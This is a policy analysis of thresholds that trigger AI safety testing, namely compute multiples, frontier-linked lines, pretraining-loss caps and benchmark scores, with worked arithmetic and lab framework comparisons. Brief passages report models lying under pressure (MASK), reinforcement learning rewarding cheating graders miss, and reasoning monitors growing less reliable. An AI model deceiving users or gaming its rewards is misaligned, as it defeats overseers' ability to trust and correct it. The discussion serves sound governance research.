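Two companies used effective compute to decide when a model needed new tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if its effective compute was at least four times that of the last model to receive one. Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. It planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, including coding and science, to track this during pretraining. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

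These multiples translate into fairly short intervals. In one of Anthropic's examples, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes seven and a half months and a sixfold increase almost ten. The *International AI Safety Report* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, the intervals shrink to six and eight months.

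Both companies added a second trigger alongside the multiple. Google DeepMind planned tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic required an assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, measured in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A LessWrong post, *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition was met, and that a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months would have been better.

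Both companies have since dropped the multiples. Google DeepMind's current framework ties assessment to its Tracked Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old testing procedure with Risk Reports, which cover all the company's deployed models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed.

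In its change log, Anthropic called version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and gave no separate reason for abandoning the multiple. The likely reason is in the older policy, where Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute an open research question and warned that it might substitute another metric. By 2026 a growing share of progress came from reinforcement learning, which a measure taken during pretraining doesn't capture. Reports on a fixed schedule can cover these gains, but if progress speeds up, more of them accumulate between reports. GovAI also notes that Risk Reports still depend largely on what the company says about itself.

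### Following the largest training run

Another rule ties the line to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run. This requires no estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such "frontier-connected" lines would capture, compared with fixed ones. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, with 30 to 40% of it going to training released models. They then divided the training compute among models by size, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models in each size band together used about ten times as much compute as those in the band one order of magnitude below. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals for 2028.

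| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, all models to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, all models to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the third counts one year at a time, so only their trends can be compared. Each year, more new models cross a fixed line than the year before, while the frontier-connected line captures about 15 a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, the actual counts fell within the 90% intervals for both kinds of line.

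The stability follows from their assumptions. In the middle of their range, the largest run takes about 16% of the year's training compute, and runs within a factor of ten of it take about 90% in total. If those runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 40% of the largest. That gives 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.16) ≈ 14 runs, however much compute the industry has. The count would change only if compute became more or less concentrated in the largest runs.

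The rule is flawed because the line rises with the frontier, while the level of capability that is dangerous does not. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, so the line is at 10²⁶, and the record grows fivefold a year. After three years the line is at 1.25 × 10²⁸. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they are 27 times as efficient by then, so a model on the line has an effective compute of 3.4 × 10²⁹, about 3,400 times the original figure. Under a fixed line, it would have grown only 27-fold. If a model at the original line could help someone make a biological weapon, developers could train far more capable models three years later without reaching the new line.

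One unusually large run could also free all other developers from oversight. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP while its competitors were still at 5 × 10²⁶, the line would rise to 10²⁷ and the competitors' unchanged models would fall below it. If the record run were secret, outsiders could not tell where the line was.

Still, the rule suits one purpose, which is finding abilities that nobody has seen before. These are likely to appear first in the most capable models, so a regulator may reasonably examine the newest 15 each year. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. With weapons assistance, it comes from absolute compute. Even for finding new abilities, the rule assumes that the most capable models use the most compute, and Anthropic's disclosure that several of its frontier-advancing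 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP weakens that assumption.

### Anchoring the line to a past frontier

A fixed frontier can also serve as a reference point. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, uses the best models of early 2024 as its example. A developer applies light testing as long as its models score below set levels on every listed benchmark of general ability and of skills related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The template leaves these levels blank for each developer to fill in, with published results as a guide. For instance, GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 57.4% on a LAB-Bench test of laboratory protocols, where human experts scored 79%.

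A model comes under stricter measures if it reaches any of these levels or has had special training on biological data. Its developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, and repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

This anchor accounts for efficiency gains without anyone having to estimate them. If a start-up matches the early-2024 frontier's benchmark scores with a hundredth of the original compute, the stricter measures apply. The anchor also accounts for differences in scale, since each score reflects what the developer's methods achieve at the scale of the actual training run. The early-2024 level is justified because people have used models of that generation widely enough to know roughly what they can do.

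The drawback is that the line becomes a benchmark score instead of an amount of compute. A developer cannot be sure of a model's score until it has trained the model, although under METR's template it forecasts from smaller runs how much compute would take it past the line. Benchmarks also have weaknesses, such as training data that contain the answers. A frozen anchor can only separate leading models from those behind them. A regulator cannot use the rule to decide which frontier models of 2026 to worry about, because all of them are far above the level of early 2024.

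### Leaving revision to an authority

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed compute line with a duty to revise it. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary", in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. A delegated act is a rule the Commission issues under powers granted by a law. It needs no new vote of approval, but Parliament or the Council of member states can object within three months and can extend that period by another three. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 during the longest wait, so the procedure itself is fast enough.

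The Commission does not appear to have used this power on the compute line, which is still at the original 10²⁵ FLOP. California's review process has not changed anything yet either, as the first annual review is due by January 2027. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt. Biden's executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the order's compute lines regularly, but the order lasted only fifteen months.

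Even a diligent authority would have to decide whether to lower or raise the line. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies reach any given capability and fall under the rules. Better defences or a better understanding of the risks could also justify raising it. They therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the line should fall. They also criticise the Act's reference to hardware. More efficient chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper, which brings in more developers, but they do not make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous.

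*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the line when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. The panel would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. This amounts to indexing by efficiency with human supervision. The panel would still learn of each gain only after somebody had trained a model that used it, and it would need developers to disclose their compute totals. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing the line at least every couple of months, far more often than California plans to.

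### Lines on revenue and research spending

A threshold based on a company's revenue or research budget does not depend on algorithmic efficiency. SB 53 already uses this kind of threshold, set at $500 million, to identify large developers. Accountants audit these figures, and a company cannot lower them by finding a better training method. But a financial threshold identifies companies, not models, so regulators would still need another measure to choose which models to examine.

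Spending limits also go out of date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines 3.7-fold annual growth in compute spending with about 2.4-fold annual growth in laboratory headcount, and its weighted average implies that research inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year. If budgets grow at a similar pace, a laboratory that spends a tenth of the limit today will reach it in two years. That is early enough if the limit is meant to catch companies before they reach the frontier. A dollar limit on each training run would be worse, because the same money buys more operations each year and those operations produce more capability.

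The table compares the rules on the three difficulties that undermine a simple efficiency index.

| Rule | Efficiency is measured late | Gains differ with scale | Developers hold the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by measured gain | Line stays too high until new estimates appear | Small experiments can understate the gain | Index depends on disclosure |
| Fixed yearly cut | Error grows until the next correction | One rate fits few developers | Needed only for corrections |
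| Tenth of the largest run | Ignores efficiency altogether | Ignores it | Record run may be secret |
| Frozen past frontier | Scores reflect gains at once, but only after training | Scores include the effect | Outsiders can retest released models |
| Review by an authority | Adds its own delay | Experts can allow for it | Needs power to demand figures |
| Revenue or research spending | Does not matter | Does not matter | Audited accounts |

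### Lessons from computers and mergers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments periodically revisit the computing technologies they control. The United States has done this with export limits on fast computers. From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. As ordinary computers became faster, presidents raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, 95 times the 1996 limit.

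These increases followed what manufacturers were selling, much as a frontier-connected line follows the largest training run. A machine of a given speed was as useful to a weapons designer in 2002 as in 1996, but a licence requirement achieves little once buyers can get the same machine elsewhere. The same argument could justify raising an AI line if anyone could already download an equally capable model.

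Merger law provides a better example of automatic indexing. Since the 1970s, American companies have had to notify the government before large mergers. The basic threshold for notification stayed at $15 million for more than two decades, and by 2000 the government was receiving nearly 5,000 notifications a year. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and tied it to gross national product from 2005. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The index works because government statisticians publish the figure every year and no merging company can influence it, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for algorithmic efficiency.

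Both of these limits rose, and each increase released companies from a duty, whereas a compute line indexed to efficiency has to fall. If efficiency triples each year, the line would drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier. Each reduction would subject smaller companies to the rules, and they would have good reason to object, so the index probably needs an exemption based on company size to survive politically.

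## Pretraining loss as a trigger

A trigger on pretraining loss, unlike an indexed compute line, needs no estimate of algorithmic efficiency, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss as a basis for industry-wide limits. Critics replied that loss does not reflect any work done on a model after pretraining, which by then accounted for much of the progress in AI.

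### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability that the model assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and reverses the sign. If the model gave the actual tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

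L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and the perplexity is e^L.

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.46, so the loss is 1.46 and the perplexity is 4.3. The model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between 4.3 equally likely tokens. A better model might assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.94 and a perplexity of 2.6.

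Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and people often use "perplexity" for either. OpenAI's published figures are losses, or "log-perplexities". They are low because OpenAI measures them on code, which is more predictable than prose.

### Why better algorithms do not outdate a loss line

A simplified formula for how loss depends on compute is

L = E + k × (A × C)^−α

where C is training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants k and α from experiments.

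For a given way of pretraining and a given test text, a fixed loss therefore corresponds to a fixed effective compute. If a new method makes A four times as large, a model reaches the loss threshold with a quarter of the physical compute, and nobody has to estimate A or change the threshold.

A loss threshold also accounts for algorithmic gains that grow with scale, because a large model's loss already reflects the whole gain. A compute index based on small experiments can misestimate these gains. The loss also reflects the benefit of secret techniques, and an inspector with access to the model could check it without learning what those techniques are.

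Developers can use smaller runs to forecast the main run's loss and stop the main run before it reaches a limit. OpenAI staff, quoted in the interview notes *GPT 4.5*, called this predictability one of the two defining features of the GPT models. The other was that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways they found hard to describe precisely.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a good compressor gives the shortest codes to the most likely tokens. If new abilities mostly come from better compression, a measure of compression should give some warning of them, even when AI systems do much of the research.

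According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. According to the notes on the GPT-4.5 interview, OpenAI chose this code because staff knew it was not on the internet, so a model could not have memorised it. Staff joked that a model *is* its loss on the company's code.

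GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be or whether anyone was testing for them. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thought AI systems could help produce a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms as early as 2027.

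The proposal, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length, has two parts. First, before anyone uses a model in this range, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety arguments. Second, they would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would cross the first limit until the field had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expected these monitors to become less reliable as models improved.

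Pachocki did not say what loss the first limit should be, and several OpenAI employees stressed online that the essay was not yet a specific proposal. Choosing a number would be hard because nobody has a theory of which abilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his comment.

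Pachocki conceded that loss is remote from evaluations anyone can act on and, relatedly, that nobody knows its floor, E. The floor affects how much more effective compute a given fall in loss requires. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute to the power −0.10, the exponent used earlier. If the floor is 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes four times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.60, it takes 110 times as much. If a regulator set successive limits at equal intervals of loss, the increase in effective compute needed to get from one to the next could therefore vary widely.

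*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that a simple power law could predict accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to weights stayed fixed. It notes that researchers have usually forecast loss because they considered forecasts of benchmark scores unreliable. If the finding holds for dangerous capabilities, developers could forecast test results directly instead of inferring them from loss, and use loss as a check. The forecast would still leave out whatever post-training adds.

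### The sudden fall of 2026

OpenAI published its pretraining losses along with the proposal. Mowshowitz points out that they hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a much larger model. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss fell substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

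METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold speed-up.

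The faster pace shortens the warning that a loss threshold gives. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A safety margin that gave evaluators ample time in 2024 could now run out before they finish designing their tests.

Part of the acceleration could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict and raise the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate GPT-4o's progress and make the early trend look too flat. This could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it would not explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026.

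The philosopher Toby Ord raised a broader worry that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Ord also objected to the use of code, because developers have emphasised code more when training recent models. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at anything else.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research it had accumulated in the meantime at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described Spud, a model from about March 2026. gw does not claim this explanation is definitely right, but considers it the one that others must improve on. If gw is right, the slope since February reflects OpenAI using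 up a backlog of research, so it is a poor guide to 2027.

Anthropic's curve is some evidence for this. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of time. That would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs and how much from better algorithms.

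Capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one scale, show no matching acceleration. On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens of output, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at using output tokens until 2025, and more at next-token prediction since. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its reports. If it is right, models with the same loss became much more capable in 2024 and 2025, and a loss threshold set in 2023 would have become a much worse trigger in the years when the curve appeared to change least.

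### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan praised loss as a research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number, and a limit could steer them towards riskier kinds of training.

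Kaplan supported the first objection by pairing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives the figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column shows what would have happened if a regulator had set a threshold of 0.89.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Trips a line at 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | No |
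| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The line would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed both stronger models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Low loss is still good evidence that a model is capable. A developer that reaches a loss of 0.904 and then applies ordinary post-training can expect a model about as good as GPT-4o. More reinforcement learning can raise capability well above that, as it did for o1 and o3, and the developer can't tell from the loss how far. Loss therefore gives a rough lower bound on the capability a developer can get from a model, but no upper bound. A model whose loss falls below the threshold is worth testing, but one whose loss stays above it may be just as dangerous.

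The figures also allow a crude estimate of how much the loss threshold missed. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. If that difference came entirely from pretraining, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o was equivalent to a fall in loss of about 0.06. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, lowering loss that much through pretraining would have taken almost three years. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator would have had to make it stricter by about 0.06 when o3 appeared. One pair of models is too few to establish how loss converts to points, but the size of the correction suggests that a loss threshold also needs to be indexed, to progress in post-training rather than pretraining.

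### How fast a loss line decays

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), measured this decay on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study includes every reasoning model that had both an available base model (the model after pretraining) and a score on the public index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights.

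Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text and code that appeared after all the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokenizers. The next step was to fit the equation

index score = a − b × loss + c × release date

in which c is the number of points that models gain each year when their loss stays the same. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It gave c = 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0.

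The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 6.9 points is 52% of a year's frontier progress, with an interval from 35% to 75%. For such models, the index score at a fixed loss line would therefore rise by about a year's worth of frontier progress every two years. To keep that score constant, a regulator would have to raise the loss at which the line trips by c/b each year.

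Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. Ivanov considers that far from certain, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve models.

The trend of 6.9 points a year could be too low or too high as a forecast of progress under a cap. Companies would move researchers and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so post-training could advance faster than it did in the sample. But developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their gains at fixed loss may come from other companies' better pretraining, which a cap on every developer would stop. The sample also contains only reasoning models, so the trend leaves out the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, such as from GPT-4o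 to o1. Another invention of that size would make a loss threshold obsolete much sooner than the trend implies.

Ivanov's points and Kaplan's are not interchangeable, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the research group, warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

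A common loss limit requires measuring every developer's loss on the same scale, and the simplest obstacle is that developers use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One model's tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other's splits it into 320 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.625. Under a common limit of 0.70, only the second developer would have to stop, although the models are equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit.

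Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and both models in the example then score 0.20. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment was not hard. Davidmanheim agreed that the proposal allowed for an adjustment, but thought a good-faith effort to reach a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Differences in test data are harder to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. If the companies exchanged test sets, they would give away trade secrets, and the text might end up in a model's training data. A model that had memorised it would get a low loss without the ability that normally goes with it.

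An independent body could instead collect fresh text, as Ivanov did with nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous material. The choice of group made little difference to the result, which also weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for open-weight models. Results on single datasets agreed less well, so an official test would need to use several. The body would also have to rerun some older models whenever it replaced the text, because every new test set has its own scale.

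Somebody would also have to run the test. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI's essay of 22 November nor a follow-up by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman provides for outside verification, but Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer could avoid crossing a limit by making its model look worse. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to some real tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

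A developer could just as easily make a milder change, so that its model always puts 10% of its probability on a meaningless token. Every other probability would shrink by a tenth, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The model would still rank all the real tokens in the same order, so its abilities would hardly change. Measured by loss, the change would undo eight months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace.

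An inspector examining the model's outputs would notice that trick. It would be harder to object if a developer left the kind of text used in the test out of pretraining and trained the model on it later. Developers already decide where pretraining ends, and Kaplan warns that the training setup and the format of the test can both change the measured loss. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. A rule could make manipulation harder by defining pretraining to include all large-scale training on text, whatever the developer calls it.

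### What a cap would encourage

Even honest developers would respond to a cap by changing how they work. Kaplan expects them to expand reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever scores well, which can include cheating that the grader fails to notice. If a cap led developers to reach the same abilities with more of this training, the resulting models could be harder to trust.

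Developers could also keep improving their pretraining methods in small experiments without using them in a large run. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, considers this a basic flaw in limits on finished models. The unused progress accumulates, and a rival who stole it could suddenly end the slowdown. If efficiency tripled every year, an 18-month cap would build up a fivefold gain for the first run after the cap ends. If gw is right that the sharp fall in OpenAI's curve in 2026 came from two years of research arriving together, that fall may be an example of accumulated progress being used all at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI research, or make companies wait before they use new models.

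The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, shares many of these doubts but still favours a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI. They consider it urgent to slow fundamental advances, so a flawed limit is better than none. A perplexity limit is also harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it sets a concrete number. They would include it in a larger set of restrictions.

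The proposal is easier to defend because the cap would be short. At Ivanov's rates, models would gain 1.7 index points under a three-month cap instead of 3.3, and developers would store up only about a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency. After two years under the cap, the stored gain would be ninefold, and models at the capped loss would have gained about 14 index points.

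## Benchmark scores and capability indices as triggers

A benchmark score reflects everything a developer has done to a model, including the reinforcement learning that pretraining loss leaves out. It is also easy to turn into a rule, such as one that covers any model that solves more than half of a set of problems. But models often saturate a new benchmark within a year or two. A capability index combines benchmarks and can outlast each of them.

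### Lines on a single test

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, published a framework in 2024 with the simplest kind of trigger, a benchmark score. If its models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench" at the end of a training run, Magic must plan a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before it develops them much further or deploys them publicly. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from recent programming contests. This was a reasonable trigger for testing at a small company, because a model that writes mediocre code is unlikely to be good at hacking. But other developers soon passed 50%. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 66% for R1, a model that anyone could download. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding problems, so a score of 50% can reflect a different level of skill from one year to the next.

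xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two lines that work the other way round, so that xAI may deploy a model only if it scores low enough. For loss of control, the criterion was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. For misuse, it was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries".

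xAI soon had a model on the wrong side of the MASK line. Its explanation was that it did not expect people to use Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the framework made no exception for particular uses. The post considered the lines nearly meaningless anyway, because meeting them is little evidence of safety. That seems right, at least for MASK. A model that lies in 49% of cases would pass, and so would a perfectly honest model that could run a cyberattack.

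xAI has since rewritten the document at least twice. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, still refers to quantitative thresholds. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

Microsoft uses benchmarks only to decide which models need a closer look. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists six general abilities as "leading indicators" of danger, including scientific reasoning, tool use and advanced software engineering. If a model has "frontier capabilities" in these areas, Microsoft assesses its weapons, hacking and autonomy skills in more depth. To avoid saturated tests, Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which "the best performing models typically score lower than 70%".

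The framework defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better than frontier performance in most of them. It set no threshold score. A Microsoft model that only equalled the best model in the world would therefore not have met the definition, however dangerous that model was. A compute threshold that follows the largest training run has the same weakness.

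Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the six abilities and the 70% rule. It still sends models with frontier capabilities to the deeper assessment, but no longer defines the term. Microsoft also dropped its own trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP and its promise to screen any model it expected to be at the frontier. It now screens the models that European, Californian or New York law covers, plus models that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the base model's compute. Microsoft therefore uses the benchmarks mainly on models that have crossed a legal compute threshold, and a highly efficient model might never be tested on them. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign of danger currently available, but intends to move towards testing for the dangerous capabilities directly.

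### How a fixed score loses its meaning

The most obvious limit of a benchmark is its maximum score. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

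If the odds of solving a typical problem grew by the same factor every month in between, the best score rose from 20% to 80% in under six months. A 50% threshold would have been informative for about that long, because no model came near it before that period and every new frontier model cleared it afterwards. Under Microsoft's 70% rule, Tier 4 would have qualified as a leading indicator for about eight months.

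Leaked problems make a score rise without any gain in ability. If a model has memorised the answers to a share s of the test and solves the rest with probability p, its expected score is

s + (1 − s) × p.

A model that can solve 40% of a benchmark's problems on its own scores 52% if a fifth of the answers were in its training data. It then crosses a 50% threshold that a stronger model without the leaked answers might not reach.

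Developers can also train on material that resembles a test without copying it. Results collected by Epoch AI show how poorly a single score can reflect general ability. Falcon-40B, an early 2023 model, solved 25% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from September 2024, solved 66%, although Epoch AI rates the two models almost equal across all their benchmarks. The newer model may have learned more arithmetic from its training data, which is a real skill, but a regulator who used GSM8K to measure general ability would have badly misjudged one of the models.

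Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, because they mark correct answers as wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, contain an error. Among the virology questions they examined, 57% did. A model with perfect knowledge would score roughly 93 or 94% on the whole test, so a trigger set at 95% might never be reached. A model that did reach it would probably have memorised some of the wrong answers.

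### The mathematics of saturation

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many large examinations, can show how quickly a test stops measuring. In its common two-parameter form, a model with ability C solves a problem of difficulty D with probability

p = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. The slope α determines how sharply p rises as ability increases.

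Suppose a test has n problems of equal difficulty. One extra unit of ability raises the expected score by about α × p(1 − p), while luck scatters the score by about √(p(1 − p) / n). Dividing the scatter by the gain gives the uncertainty in the estimate of ability:

standard error of C = 1 / (α × √(n × p(1 − p))).

Each problem therefore contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.029 when p = 0.97. A test that needs 100 problems to measure a model at 50% would need about 860 to measure a model at 97% equally well, and almost 1,070 at GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so after a score that high, the next model can improve by only about one answer.

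The formula is symmetrical, so a test that models almost always fail is as uninformative as one they almost always pass. At 5%, the best model's score when Tier 4 came out, each problem provides about a fifth as much information as it would at 50%. A regulator who picks an extremely hard test to make a threshold last longer will get little warning as models approach it.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

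The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same equation to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

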